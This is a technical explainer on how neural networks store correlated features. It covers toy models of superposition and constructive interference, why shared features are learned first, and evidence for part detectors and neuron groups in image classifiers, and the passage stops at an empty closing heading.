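The toy model's preference for right angles also depends partly on a design choice. The model reads out each feature along the same direction it uses to store that feature, so features interfere unless they are at right angles. Shi and colleagues note that a separate readout can reduce the resulting error without moving the feature directions. For example, if fur is at (1, 0) and ears are 60 degrees away at (0.50, 0.87), a readout for fur along (1, −0.58) gives 1 for fur and 0 for ears. The next layer of a classifier has its own weights and could do the same, so a classifier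 has less need for perpendicular features than the toy model does.

The effect of merging also depends on the task. The toy model has to recover how strong fur and ears each are, so merging increases its error only because it loses the difference between them. Their sum could be enough for a classifier with a single animal label, but one that has to tell apart dog breeds with different ears would need the difference. Shi and colleagues argue more generally that the geometry depends on the training objective and the distribution of the features, not on correlation alone. They cite a related toy model with a different objective, in which many features share one large block of dimensions instead of forming the small shapes found by Elhage and colleagues.

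The hidden layer of the toy model has no ReLU of its own, so nothing makes a feature align with a particular neuron. The experiments on bundles therefore predict the angles between feature directions, but not that there will be an animal neuron or a building neuron.

Finally, the bundled features in the toy data always appear together or not at all, whereas at least 17 percent of Greene's city-centre photographs contain a window but no door. With the unit-length directions in the table above, a window without a door would produce half-strength false readings in the hexagon for both the door and ears.

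## What changes when features are only partly correlated?

When features are only partly correlated, merging them loses more information than merging features that always occur together. Letting their directions overlap can still help, because the presence of one feature is evidence for the other. Correlation also affects the order of learning. Networks tend to learn what many inputs share before learning how those inputs differ, and during training, image classifiers can tell animals from artefacts long before they can tell individual classes apart.

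### How much correlation makes merging worthwhile

When a model stores two on-off features in one hidden dimension, the loss from merging them depends on how correlated they are. Suppose fur and ears are each present in a fraction p of images, both are present in a fraction q, and the model has no bias. If the model stores them in opposite directions, they cancel whenever both are present. This gives a squared error of 2, or 2q on average. If the model merges them, it makes no error when both are present. When only one is present, it outputs one half for each, which gives a squared error of 1/2. This happens with probability 2(p − q), so the average loss is p − q.

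| Share of images with fur that also show ears (q/p) | Loss from opposite directions | Loss from merging |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | p |
| 1/3 | 0.67p | 0.67p |
| 2/3 | 1.33p | 0.33p |
| 1 | 2p | 0 |

Merging becomes the better option once more than a third of the images with fur also show ears. Real bundles can easily pass that point. At least 69 percent of Greene's city-centre photographs that contain a window also contain a door. A model this small has only crude options, but one with more dimensions can give each feature its own direction and still let related directions overlap.

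### Interference that helps

Prieto, Mediano and colleagues studied this case in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, using text rather than images. They took WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and kept the 10,000 most frequent words after discarding very common ones such as prepositions. They turned each run of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs into a list of 10,000 ones and zeros, with a one for each word that appears in the run. This produced about 1.6 million training samples. Each word is a feature whose true value is known, and the correlations between features come from the text. "January", for example, appears with "December" more often than with "August".

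Their autoencoder has m hidden units and the same form as the one in the 2022 toy experiments. In those experiments, interference was mainly noise for the ReLU to remove.

Interference can play a different role if the features vary in only a few independent ways. The covariance matrix records how strongly each pair of features varies together, and its rank is the number of independent directions in which the features vary. If the rank is no greater than m, a linear autoencoder can rebuild every feature exactly by projecting the data onto those directions. For a linear autoencoder, with each feature's average subtracted, the interference is

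Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ = (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²) xᵢ − εᵢ

where εᵢ is the remaining reconstruction error. When that error is zero, the interference is exactly the part of the feature that its own signal leaves out. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

For example, suppose fur, ears and eyes always appear together at equal strength, and a model stores all three along one hidden dimension with weights of 1/√3. The readout of fur gets 1/3 each from fur, ears and eyes, which adds up to the correct value of 1. Removing the interference from ears and eyes would make the readout worse, because it would leave only 1/3.

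The same arrangement makes a feature hard to recover when it appears without the rest of its bundle. If a dog faces away from the camera and only its fur is visible, the features for fur, ears and eyes all read 1/3. A bias of −1/3 followed by a ReLU removes the false readings for ears and eyes, but it also removes the correct reading for fur and lowers the readings for a complete bundle from 1 to 2/3.

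Real covariance matrices rarely have exactly low rank, but a few principal components often account for most of the variance. The error εᵢ is then small but not zero. The two mechanisms can work together here, with the overlaps supplying part of the signal and the ReLU and a negative bias removing much of the remaining interference.

### Why small weights favour overlap

Constructive interference also needs smaller weights. To store a feature and filter out interference with a ReLU, a model needs a direction of length about 1, so storing d features takes a total squared length of about d. A projection onto m dimensions has a total squared length of exactly m. In the example above, storing fur, ears and eyes separately would take a total squared length of 3, while the shared dimension takes 1. For 10,000 words and 200 hidden dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 and 200.

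Many networks are trained with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay and a small hidden layer together push a model towards the projection, even if the model has a ReLU. The comparison overstates the practical difference, since a model with 200 dimensions would not store all 10,000 words at full length.

Prieto and colleagues first tested the effect of the number of hidden dimensions on artificial data with 12 features arranged like the months of the year, so that neighbours tended to appear together. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU model placed the features in a circle, as PCA would. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs instead. Six dimensions are just enough to give each of the six pairs its own axis. With 12 dimensions, every feature had its own axis.

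The text models behaved similarly. With 200 hidden dimensions, the word directions formed clusters by meaning, such as sports, verbs and proper names. At 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but weight decay brought them back. Different groups of words also lost their structure at different sizes. The directions for the months became nearly perpendicular while those for the Roman numerals, which are rarer, were still ordered. A difference in frequency alone could therefore lead a layer to store the features of a common bundle at right angles and those of a rarer bundle with overlap.

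The clusters are limited evidence of what a model can recover, because they appeared even among words that the model reconstructed badly, with less than 30 percent of their variance explained. A model can place a word near related words by learning the dimensions they share, without learning enough to tell the word apart from its neighbours. If the same is true of a classifier, finding an ear direction close to a fur direction would not show that the classifier can distinguish ears from fur.

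A meaningful arrangement does not always come from co-occurrence. In another experiment, Prieto and colleagues trained a network to state the compass direction between pairs of American cities. No pair appeared more than once, so the cities were uncorrelated, but the network still arranged them like a map. It had learned to represent coordinates, which the task requires. Keeping only the directions that represented coordinates lowered the network's accuracy from 98 to 93 percent, while removing them lowered it to 22 percent.

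### Linear and non-linear superposition

The word "Beatles" shows how the mechanisms combine. It is too rare to get a dimension nearly to itself, and the model reconstructs it very poorly when it is the only word in the input. In 81 percent of the validation samples that contain "Beatles", the reconstruction is better than it is for the word alone, because related words add to its readout. When those related words appear without "Beatles", the ReLU and the bias suppress the false readout. "Christmas" behaves similarly: its readout is only 0.2 when it appears alone, and words such as "December" raise it. The readout is therefore weaker when "Christmas" appears in an unusual context.

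Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of superposition by the decoder needed to recover a feature. In both, the feature's direction overlaps with at least one other feature's. The superposition is linear if a weighted sum of the hidden activations, plus a constant, recovers the feature to a chosen accuracy. It is non-linear if only a non-linear decoder, such as one with a ReLU, reaches that accuracy. Accuracy here is R², the share of the feature's variance that the decoder explains.

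Linear and ReLU decoders can perform very differently even with two features. When a model stores two sparse, independent features in opposite directions along one dimension, a ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly, but Shi and colleagues note that every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. If the features are fur and ears, the hidden value is fur minus ears, so a linear decoder can't distinguish a lack of fur from the presence of ears. A linear decoder can do much better when features are correlated. For example, the months in the text model are in linear superposition, with an R² of 0.98, although no two are perpendicular.

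In one model with 800 hidden dimensions, using a threshold of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition. The remaining 5,405 of the 10,000 words were in neither group, most of them presumably because the model did not recover them well enough.

These figures do not measure how often interference helps. A frequent word may pass the linear test because its direction is almost perpendicular to the others, and the definition requires only some overlap. A word that needs a ReLU may still benefit from its context, as "Beatles" does. The threshold is also lenient, because a word can pass with half of its variance unexplained.

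The account extends the 2022 results. Elhage and colleagues had already found related features side by side in a crowded layer, but there the overlap was mainly a drawback of fitting the features into limited space. In the text data, many words vary together along a few shared dimensions, so overlap can both improve reconstruction and reduce the weight required.

It is unknown how far this carries over to photographs. Prieto and colleagues repeated the main results on a second collection of text and found similar clusters in a small transformer, but they tested no image classifier. They also say they lack a full mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates. In their experiments, longer runs of text had stronger shared structure, and for these runs a linear decoder could recover more of what the ReLU model reconstructed. By analogy, constructive interference might be more useful in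 a classifier's late layers, which take in the whole photograph, than in its early ones.

### Shared features are learned first

Correlation can shape learning even when a network has room for every feature. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) worked out how this happens in a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by two successive weight matrices with no ReLU between them. The input identifies an item, such as a canary, and the network learns to list the item's features. Two matrices can't compute anything that one can't, but they learn differently.

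The analysis starts from the table of items and features and splits it into modes using singular value decomposition. Each mode pairs a pattern across items with a pattern across features, and its singular value s measures how much of the table the mode accounts for. If the weights start small, the network learns each mode independently. Its strength a at time t is

a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

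where a₀ is the starting strength and τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate. The strength stays near zero for a while, rises quickly and levels off at s. The time this takes is about (τ/s) ln(s/a₀), so modes with large singular values come first.

Take two items, a dog and a cat. Both have fur, ears and eyes, the dog also has a long muzzle, and the cat also has slit pupils. Each item has four features and they share three, so the table of dot products between items is

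[4 3; 3 4]

with eigenvalues 4 + 3 = 7 and 4 − 3 = 1. The singular values are the square roots of these, √7 and 1. The first mode covers what the dog and cat have in common, and the second covers the difference between them. Leaving aside the logarithm, the network learns the first mode √7, or about 2.6, times sooner. With a starting strength of 0.001, the logarithm reduces the ratio to 2.3.

The next table follows the network's predictions for the dog from that starting strength, with time in units of τ.

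| Time | Fur, ears and eyes | Long muzzle | Slit pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 2.5 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| 3.5 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 6.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

By time 2.5, the network predicts the shared features correctly, but its other predictions for the dog are still largely those for a generic animal, with a long muzzle and slit pupils each predicted at roughly half strength. The false prediction of slit pupils peaks at about 0.45 and disappears as the network learns the second mode. Saxe and colleagues found the same pattern in a model that temporarily predicted that salmon can fly, and they compare such errors to temporary false beliefs in children.

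This result requires depth. In a network with a single weight matrix, the learning time is about τ ln(s/a₀). This grows only logarithmically with the singular value s, so the network would learn the shared features and the differences at almost the same time.

The result extends to larger hierarchies. When items form a hierarchy, with animals divided into birds and fish and plants into trees and flowers, broader divisions usually have larger singular values, so the network separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish. But the singular values also depend on how similar the categories are. If intermediate categories are especially unlike one another, their distinctions can have the largest singular values, and the network then learns them first. Saxe and colleagues suggest this as one reason people often learn names such as "bird" before "animal" or "robin".

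### When a partial bundle is too weak to learn

A bundle doesn't have to be perfect for a deep linear network to find it. Saxe and colleagues considered a category in which K_f features each appear with probability p in K_o items, while features appear elsewhere with a lower background probability q. In a dataset of N_o items and N_f features, the category's coherence is

C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

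If C is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category at all. Above 1, it recovers the category more accurately as C grows.

Their example has 1,000 items, 1,600 features and a category of 40 items and 40 features. If each of the category's features appears in 60 percent of items inside the category and 20 percent outside it, the first factor is 1 and the coherence is 1.26, just enough for the network to learn the category. At 40 percent inside the category, the coherence falls to 0.32, and the network can't distinguish the category from background noise. The network can therefore learn a bundle even when many of its features are missing from individual items, particularly if the bundle is large and its features are rare elsewhere, but it can't learn a bundle whose coherence is too low.

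The theory assumes that the inputs are almost uncorrelated with one another, but photographs of dogs and cats resemble each other before any learning takes place. Hacohen and Weinshall (2021) studied correlations in the input itself in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*. They found that wide linear networks learn much faster along the larger principal components of the data. The same tendency affected the order in which non-linear networks learned, mostly early in training.

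### Do image classifiers learn broad groups first?

Image classifiers do seem to learn broad groups first. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) found early evidence of this in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, which examined which classes a network confuses. They trained AlexNet, a convolutional classifier from 2012, on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. After one epoch, or pass through the training data, the network already mostly confused natural objects with other natural objects and artefacts with other artefacts. After the second epoch, these two groups were more distinct and smaller groups had appeared within them.

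That pattern alone is hard to interpret, because two large groups are easier to tell apart by luck than 1,000 classes. Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) controlled for this in *Hypernym Bias*. They trained networks on the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes and checked whether each prediction at least fell in the right group. The groups were 522 classes of artefacts, 398 of animals and 80 of other things. For comparison, they randomly assigned the classes to three groups of the same sizes, so that guessing would do equally well in both cases.

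ResNet-50, a convolutional network, took 6 epochs to reach 95 percent of its final accuracy on the real groups and 64 epochs on the random groups. Accuracy on the real groups was also ahead early in training in a smaller ResNet, MobileNet-V3 and a vision transformer, so the effect isn't confined to one design. Finer groupings took longer to learn, as the linear theory would predict. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images with 100 classes in 20 groups, gave a similar result.

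Malashin and colleagues suggest that classes in the same group share features, so the neurons that detect those features are active more often and learn faster. This is close to the dog and cat example, but their experiment measured labels, not features such as fur or windows. A network might, for instance, separate animals from artefacts by their backgrounds without learning any bundle of parts. The artefacts also include far more than buildings.

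Researchers agree less about which layers hold the broad distinctions. Alsallakh and colleagues reported that the early layers of AlexNet separated broad groups almost as well as its output did. Malashin and colleagues trained probes on several layers of ResNet-50 and found that the later layers were consistently better, for broad groups as well as for individual classes. Learning a distinction early in training is therefore different from computing it in an early layer. Malashin and colleagues also tested whether broad groups depend less on fine visual detail in the first phase of training, and found that they do not.

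The arrangement of classes inside the network also changes during training. The distances between classes in the top layers of ResNet-50 quickly came to resemble those in WordNet, a database that organises nouns into a hierarchy. The correlation between the two sets of distances peaked at about 0.6 halfway through training and then declined. An investigator who examined only the finished network could underestimate how strongly it had grouped related classes earlier in training.

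In a smaller test, Yamada, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex*) trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 and split the training signal (the errors that drive learning) into a part that separates the 20 groups and a part that separates classes within a group. The within-group share grew from 68 to 74 percent over 200 epochs, which is consistent with the network learning the broad distinctions first. The shift is modest, and they describe the test as preliminary.

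## Do image classifiers have detectors for fur, ears, windows and doors?

Image classifiers have detectors for some parts of animals and objects, but many are weak, and most concepts take several neurons to detect well. The best detectors are for large or distinctive parts, such as heads and wheels. Most of the evidence comes from convolutional networks studied between 2016 and 2020.

### Matching neurons to labelled regions

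Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced a systematic way to name neurons, which they call units, in *Network Dissection*. The method needs images in which people have outlined what is visible, so they merged five labelled collections into one called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the left front leg of a black cat counts as cat, leg and black. The
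 label is just "leg" because Broden ignores distinctions such as left and front.

The method names a unit in five steps:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions across the whole dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and keep the region above the threshold, M.
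4. Compare M with the pixels labelled as each concept, L, using intersection over union (IoU).
5. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, as long as it exceeds 0.04.

The IoU is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in either, with each count summed over the images:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

Suppose a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels, doors cover another 1,000, and 400 pixels are in both. The union is 1,600 pixels, so the IoU is 0.25. The cutoff of 0.04 is much lower. Two regions of equal size reach it when they share just under 8 percent of their pixels, which is still far above chance. If doors covered 0.5 percent of all pixels, a region placed at random would overlap them by about 0.5 percent of its area.

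A low IoU can also understate how well a unit detects a concept. A region that covers 0.5 percent of the pixels can't have an IoU above 0.05 with a concept that covers 10 percent. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, found an aeroplane unit in VGG-16, a deeper convolutional network, with an IoU of only 0.09. They could separate aeroplanes from other ImageNet objects using only the unit's peak activation, with 86 percent accuracy averaged over the two groups.

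### How many units match parts?

Far more units match whole objects than parts. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) used human descriptions to sort the units of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. People could interpret 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer. Of those 194, 114 detected objects and 16 detected parts. No units in the first two layers detected parts.

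Raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic method's names for the interpretable units in the last layer. People described one unit in the fourth layer as a window detector, but the method named it "chequered", after a texture. Rows of windows look chequered, so the unit may respond to the pattern whether or not it belongs to a building.

In VGG-16, also trained on scenes, the 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part. However, in this study Bau and colleagues counted the top, bottom, left and right halves of each of 335 object classes as parts, so halves make up 1,340 of the 1,452 part labels. A unit that responds to the top half of a house would count as a part detector, but it wouldn't be evidence that the network detects windows. The labels also came from another neural network, not from people, and that network's average IoU on parts was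 only 0.29.

Both networks classify scenes, which may explain why they have so few part units. For a network that has to recognise bedrooms, a bed is one part of the scene, even though a person would call it a whole object.

If features are directions, a random direction might be as easy to interpret as a neuron. Bau and colleagues tested this by applying a random rotation to the 256 activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The rotation preserved the layer's information, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80 percent. Individual neurons therefore have some special status in a trained classifier, which the toy models of bundles give no reason to expect.

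### Ears and eyes have weak detectors

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) ran the most direct test for detectors of animal parts, in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*. They checked the filters of an AlexNet, trained to classify ImageNet photographs and then to detect objects, against 105 labelled parts of 16 kinds of object.

The researchers made the parts much easier for the filters to detect. They showed the network only the area around the correct object, in photographs from its training set. For each filter and part, they fitted a correction that moved and resized the filter's responses to fit the part. They also searched for the combination of filters that detected each part best. They scored the results by average precision, which is 100 for a detector that finds every instance with no false alarms.

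Even so, only 34 of the 105 parts scored above 30, which they call a generous threshold. The table gives some of their results for the last convolutional layer.

| Part | Best single filter | Best combination found |
|---|---|---|
| Horse torso | 65.2 | 72.3 |
| Cat head | 53.9 | 59.1 |
| Cow muzzle | 16.7 | 26.2 |
| Cat ear | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| Horse ear | 6.1 | 6.6 |
| Cat eye | 4.3 | 5.6 |

The scores for ears and eyes are poor. Cat eyes do somewhat better in the second layer, but still score only 12.0. Part size explains much of the difference between parts, with a correlation of 0.7 between relative size and score. Bicycle wheels and people's heads are exceptions, scoring around 60 despite being fairly small. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute these high scores to how useful the parts are for recognising the object. A network can therefore have a good detector for one member of a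 bundle and a poor one for another, even if both appear in the same photographs.

The result depends on how strict the test is. For 71 of the 105 parts, some combination of filters found more than half of the instances, but these combinations often responded to other regions too. The extra training on object detection made little difference. Averaged over all parts, the best combinations scored 24.2 in this network, 23.2 in an AlexNet trained only to classify ImageNet photographs and 18.1 in one trained on scenes. The collection has no buildings, so the study didn't test for their windows and doors.

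In a second test, people looked at the ten images of each object class that most activated each filter. On average, only 7 percent of filters matched a part of a given class. This is compatible with the 194 interpretable units out of 256 because the 7 percent covers one class at a time. A wheel filter counts for cars and not for cats, and a filter for whole objects doesn't count at all.

### Most concepts need several filters

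To measure how much information about a concept a single filter leaves out, Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, trained a weighted sum of all the filters in a layer for each Broden concept. They compared this sum with the best single filter on new images, both at outlining the concept and at deciding whether it appeared anywhere in the image.

In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the weighted sum did at least as well as the single filter at outlining 76 percent of concepts and at recognising 88 percent. Most of the exceptions were concepts with few training examples or very small objects, which suggests that the weights were hard to learn rather than that one filter was enough.

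The number of filters needed depends on the task. Outlining performance peaked at about 8 filters for parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Recognition of most kinds of concept kept improving up to about 50 filters. The figure of 8 for parts is probably too low, since Fong and Vedaldi say that learning to outline small parts became less stable as they added filters.

A concept that takes several filters to detect isn't necessarily in superposition. One filter could detect ears that point left and another ears that point right. As with any probe, some of the filters might also detect other members of the bundle, such as fur. Outlining the ears is a stricter test, because a fur filter would mark the whole animal instead of just the ears.

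Individual filters also help represent several concepts. One filter in AlexNet's last convolutional layer is active on the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. This is easy to interpret as a single feature that the animals share, just as bundles of features in photographs overlap.

### How InceptionV1 assembles cars and dog heads

The studies above compare activations with labels. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues also examined the weights between neurons, which show how one detector is built from others. In a convolutional network, two neurons are connected by a small grid of weights, such as 5 by 5. The sign of each weight determines whether the earlier feature excites the later neuron (positive) or inhibits it (negative) when the feature appears at that position.

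The car detector responds to windows above and wheels below because its weights for each feature depend on position. Suppose a neuron has only two positions, where windows have a weight of +1 at the top and −1 at the bottom, wheels have the reverse, and the bias is −1. A normal car gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The same car upside down gives −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, which the ReLU turns into zero. Position-dependent weights let the neuron distinguish the two images, which co-occurrence alone can't do because windows and wheels appear together in both.

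InceptionV1 assembles dog heads from eyes, snouts, fur and tongues in a more elaborate way. Over three layers, it has one set of neurons for heads that face left and a mirrored set for heads that face right. The two sets inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to a head facing either direction. Some neurons detect a head with a neck, and respond only when the head is on the correct side. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised, because the network could have detected eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. Some connections do bypass the left and right neurons, letting the parts influence later head detectors more directly.

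This network appears to have detectors for at least three of the features in the original illustration. Olah and colleagues mention floppy-ear detectors in later layers, and the circuits above use detectors for eyes and fur. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, a related article on the early layers traces how fur detectors form in the fifth layer. The windows in the car circuit are car windows, so they are weaker evidence about buildings.

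Weights are stronger evidence than matching images because they show what a neuron computes from its inputs. But these circuits are selected examples from one network. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and a few other simple features in several networks, and they call even that evidence anecdotal.

### Why would cats and cars share a neuron?

InceptionV1 also has neurons that respond to features from more than one bundle. The best-known example responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When Olah and colleagues generated images to activate it, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no obvious common feature. Cat faces and cat legs belong to the same bundle, since they often appear in the same photograph, but car fronts presumably don't belong to it.

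The network has a pure car neuron in an earlier layer, then spreads the car feature over dog neurons in a later one, so it can separate cars from dogs before it mixes them. Olah and colleagues conclude that the mixing is in some sense deliberate, because it saves neurons for more important tasks.

Features that rarely co-occur share neurons, roughly as the toy models would predict. In those models, such features point in opposite directions, but a neuron followed by a ReLU can't have a negative output. Cats and cars therefore both give positive values, and the network needs other neurons to tell them apart. It is also an assumption that these features rarely co-occur. Dogs and cars do appear together in street photographs, and the article doesn't report how often.

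Another possible explanation for such neurons is that their subjects look alike in a way that people miss. Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on scenes and found that a unit for white dogs became a unit for waterfalls. For 109 of the 117 units that changed concept, the old and new concepts were similar in shape, texture, colour or type of object. During such a change, a unit might respond to both concepts because they look alike. This explanation seems less likely for the cat and car neuron, given the images that activate it.

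A neuron could also respond to a mixture of features because training left the features at an arbitrary angle to the neurons. This could happen even in a layer with enough neurons for every feature. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, made units in AlexNet much harder to interpret but did not reduce accuracy. Bau and colleagues suspect that it makes it easy for features to rotate away from the neurons during training.

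If the cause is too few units, a wider layer should have more distinct detectors. When Bau and colleagues tripled the last convolutional layer of a modified AlexNet from 256 to 768 units, many more concepts matched a unit. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts. This is consistent with superposition but supports it only weakly, because tripling the number of units also triples the chances to match a concept.

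The explanations make different predictions about which features will be paired. A shortage of room should favour pairing features that rarely appear together, while shared appearance should favour pairing features that look alike. Rotation predicts neither pattern. Two examples from one network are too few to decide between the explanations.

### Door units in an image generator

The clearest experiment on doors used an image generator, not a classifier. The generator was a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to turn random numbers into realistic images. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) labelled the network's units by comparing their activation maps with the objects in the generated images. A unit can match an object without causing it to appear, so the paper also tested whether forcing units on or off made objects appear or disappear.

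In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues applied this to a GAN trained on photographs of churches. They chose the 20 units that best matched doors and switched them on at one location at a time, in 10,000 generated images. Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially where there was already a window, but almost never in trees or the sky. The style and size of each door suited the building. The team set the 20 units to the same levels every time, so the differences must have come from how later layers combined those units with their surroundings.

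This shows that the generator has units that cause doors to appear in its images and that it relates doors to buildings. The result may not carry over to classifiers. A generator has to put doors in plausible places to produce realistic images, but a classifier may be able to recognise a church without using the position of its door.

### Part features in newer models

Researchers now look for part detectors in dictionary entries as well as in neurons. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses "unit" for anything that gives one number per input, such as a neuron, a direction or a dictionary entry, so that the same tests can apply to all of them. The dictionary entries for object parts described earlier come from vision transformers, so part features are not limited to older convolutional networks.

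Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, built the dictionary into the model instead of adding it after training. They started from CLIP, which learns to match images with captions and can classify a photograph by comparing it with the label names. They expanded its output to 55,296 numbers and added a ReLU, which left fewer than 1 percent of them active at a time. Giving features more dimensions did not reduce this model's average accuracy on six classification tests, which was 75.6 percent, compared with 75.1 percent for the ordinary version.

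They measured how interpretable the features were by calculating how similar the images that activate each feature are to one another. On ImageNet photographs, their features averaged 0.549, compared with about 0.52 for two sets of sparse autoencoder features and 0.485 for the whole dataset. This measure can't identify detectors for individual parts, because a feature active on every dog photograph would get the same score whether it detected fur, ears or the whole dog.

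## Do neurons form an animal group and a building group?

Researchers have found groups of neurons for dog faces, curves and scenes in image networks, but they have not found an animal group and a separate building group. Few of them were looking for those two groups, and whether they exist depends on what counts as a group. The table lists several reasons to group two neurons, using a fur detector and an ear detector as the example.

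| Criterion | Two neurons belong together if | Fur and ear detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Similar meaning | They respond to the same thing in the same place | Mostly apart, since most fur is not on ears |
| Joint activation | They are active on the same photographs | Together |
| Shared wiring | They have strong connections to the same neurons | Together if both feed a dog neuron |
| Effect of removal | Removing either one harms the same classes | Together if the classifier relies on both |

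A grass detector could also join them under joint activation, if most dogs in the photographs stand on grass.

### Neurons that detect the same thing

Park, Das and colleagues (2021), in *NeuroCartography*, grouped neurons with similar meanings within each layer of InceptionV1. For each neuron, they found the 200 ImageNet photographs that activate it most. They measured the similarity of two neurons as the intersection over union (IoU) of their sets of photographs, which is 0.33 if the sets share 100 photographs.

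A hashing method saves them from comparing every pair. The probability that it groups two neurons with similarity s is

1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

where r and b are settings. With the values they chose, r = 3 and b = 2,000, this step is lenient. Neurons that share only 36 of their 200 photographs have about an 86 percent chance of ending up together. Car neurons may therefore join road neurons, because cars and roads often appear in the same photographs.

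A second step separates such neurons by comparing where they are active in each image. It uses r = 15 and b = 20, so two neurons whose active areas have a similarity of 0.8 have about an even chance of matching on an image. One match among up to 100 sampled images is enough to keep them together.

The first step groups neurons by photograph and the second by position within the photograph, so the final groups are narrower than the bundles. Neurons for the faces of different dog breeds can share a group, but a dog-face neuron and a dog-tail neuron normally can't, because faces and tails appear in different places. The second step even separates detectors for curves of different orientations.

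Park and colleagues tested the groups on 244 people, who saw example patches for six neurons at a time and picked out any they thought belonged together. When five neurons came from one automatic group and the sixth was an intruder, people included the intruder 11.8 percent of the time, compared with 6.1 percent for groups chosen by hand. When all six neurons were random, the error rate was 30.6 percent, so people often see groups where there are none.

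### A map of neurons that are active together

The second part of NeuroCartography is closer to the idea of a bundle. It places every neuron on a map, where a "dog face" neuron lies near neurons for "furry body" and "furry head". To make the map, Park and colleagues gave each neuron i a vector Vᵢ. They then sampled pairs of neurons that had a photograph in common among their top 200, and adjusted the vectors to reduce the following loss for each pair:

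−log σ(Vᵢ · Vⱼ) − Σₘ [log(1 − σ(Vᵢ · Vₘ)) + log(1 − σ(Vⱼ · Vₘ))]

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and m runs over ten randomly chosen neurons. The first term pulls the pair together, and the sum pushes both members away from the random neurons. A final step reduces the vectors to two dimensions.

The dog neurons are close together on the map because the method places neurons near each other if they are active on the same photographs. This doesn't show that the network keeps animals separate from buildings. The map's vectors are also not the feature directions inside the network. In the earlier two-neuron example, the directions for fur and ears were at right angles, but their detectors would still be neighbours on this map.

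A network with an independent detector for each part would produce much the same groups, as long as the photographs contained the bundles. To learn about the network itself, one would have to compare how often two neurons are active together with how often their features appear together. If both figures were 80 percent, the photographs alone would explain why the neurons are neighbours.

The map can still reveal unexpected patterns. Park and colleagues noticed a few neurons far from all the others and found that they detect watermarks, which appear on photographs of cars, dogs and pineapples. These neurons are therefore often active together but have no strong link to any subject. But each neuron has only one place on the map, so the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and car fronts can't be in both a cat region and a car region. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their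 method can't split it.

The system also provides more direct evidence about the network by letting users set a group's activations to 1, without any photograph, and follow the effect through the later layers. Activating a "dog face" group in the middle of the network led to "furry dog face" detectors in later layers and to groups that matter for several breeds, including the beagle. This result depends on the weights, so shared photographs can't produce it directly. But it is a selected example, and setting a whole activation map to 1 is like showing the network dog faces at every position at once.

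### Groups that feed one another

In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) automatically traced connections between groups in ResNet-50 and InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). They started from the output neuron for one class and selected the 16 neurons in the layer below that contributed most to it. To estimate each neuron's contribution, they raised its activation from zero in small steps and averaged its effect over those steps. They then repeated the process for each selected neuron, one layer at a time.

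The grouping method collects the 50 image patches that activate each neuron most and sorts them into types. Two neurons are in the same group if they share a type of patch, so a neuron that responds to several types can belong to several groups. The strength of the link between two groups is the sum of the contributions between their neurons.

In one late layer of GoogLeNet, switching off the selected neurons reduced accuracy on the tested classes to nearly zero, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect.

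However, the groups for an animal class need not represent parts of the animal. For the class "bee", Cao and colleagues found groups in ResNet-50 for the bee itself, pink petals and green backgrounds. When the network had wrongly labelled a photograph as a bee, switching off the petal group or the background group changed the label. If a bundle consists of whatever the network uses to recognise an animal, the bee's bundle includes the petal and background groups.

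Each of these circuits covers one class and uses patches from photographs that the network assigns to that class. Finding an animal group would require comparing the circuits for many classes, to see whether the circuits for dogs share more neurons with those for cats and bees than with those for churches and barns.

### Removing neurons that serve one task

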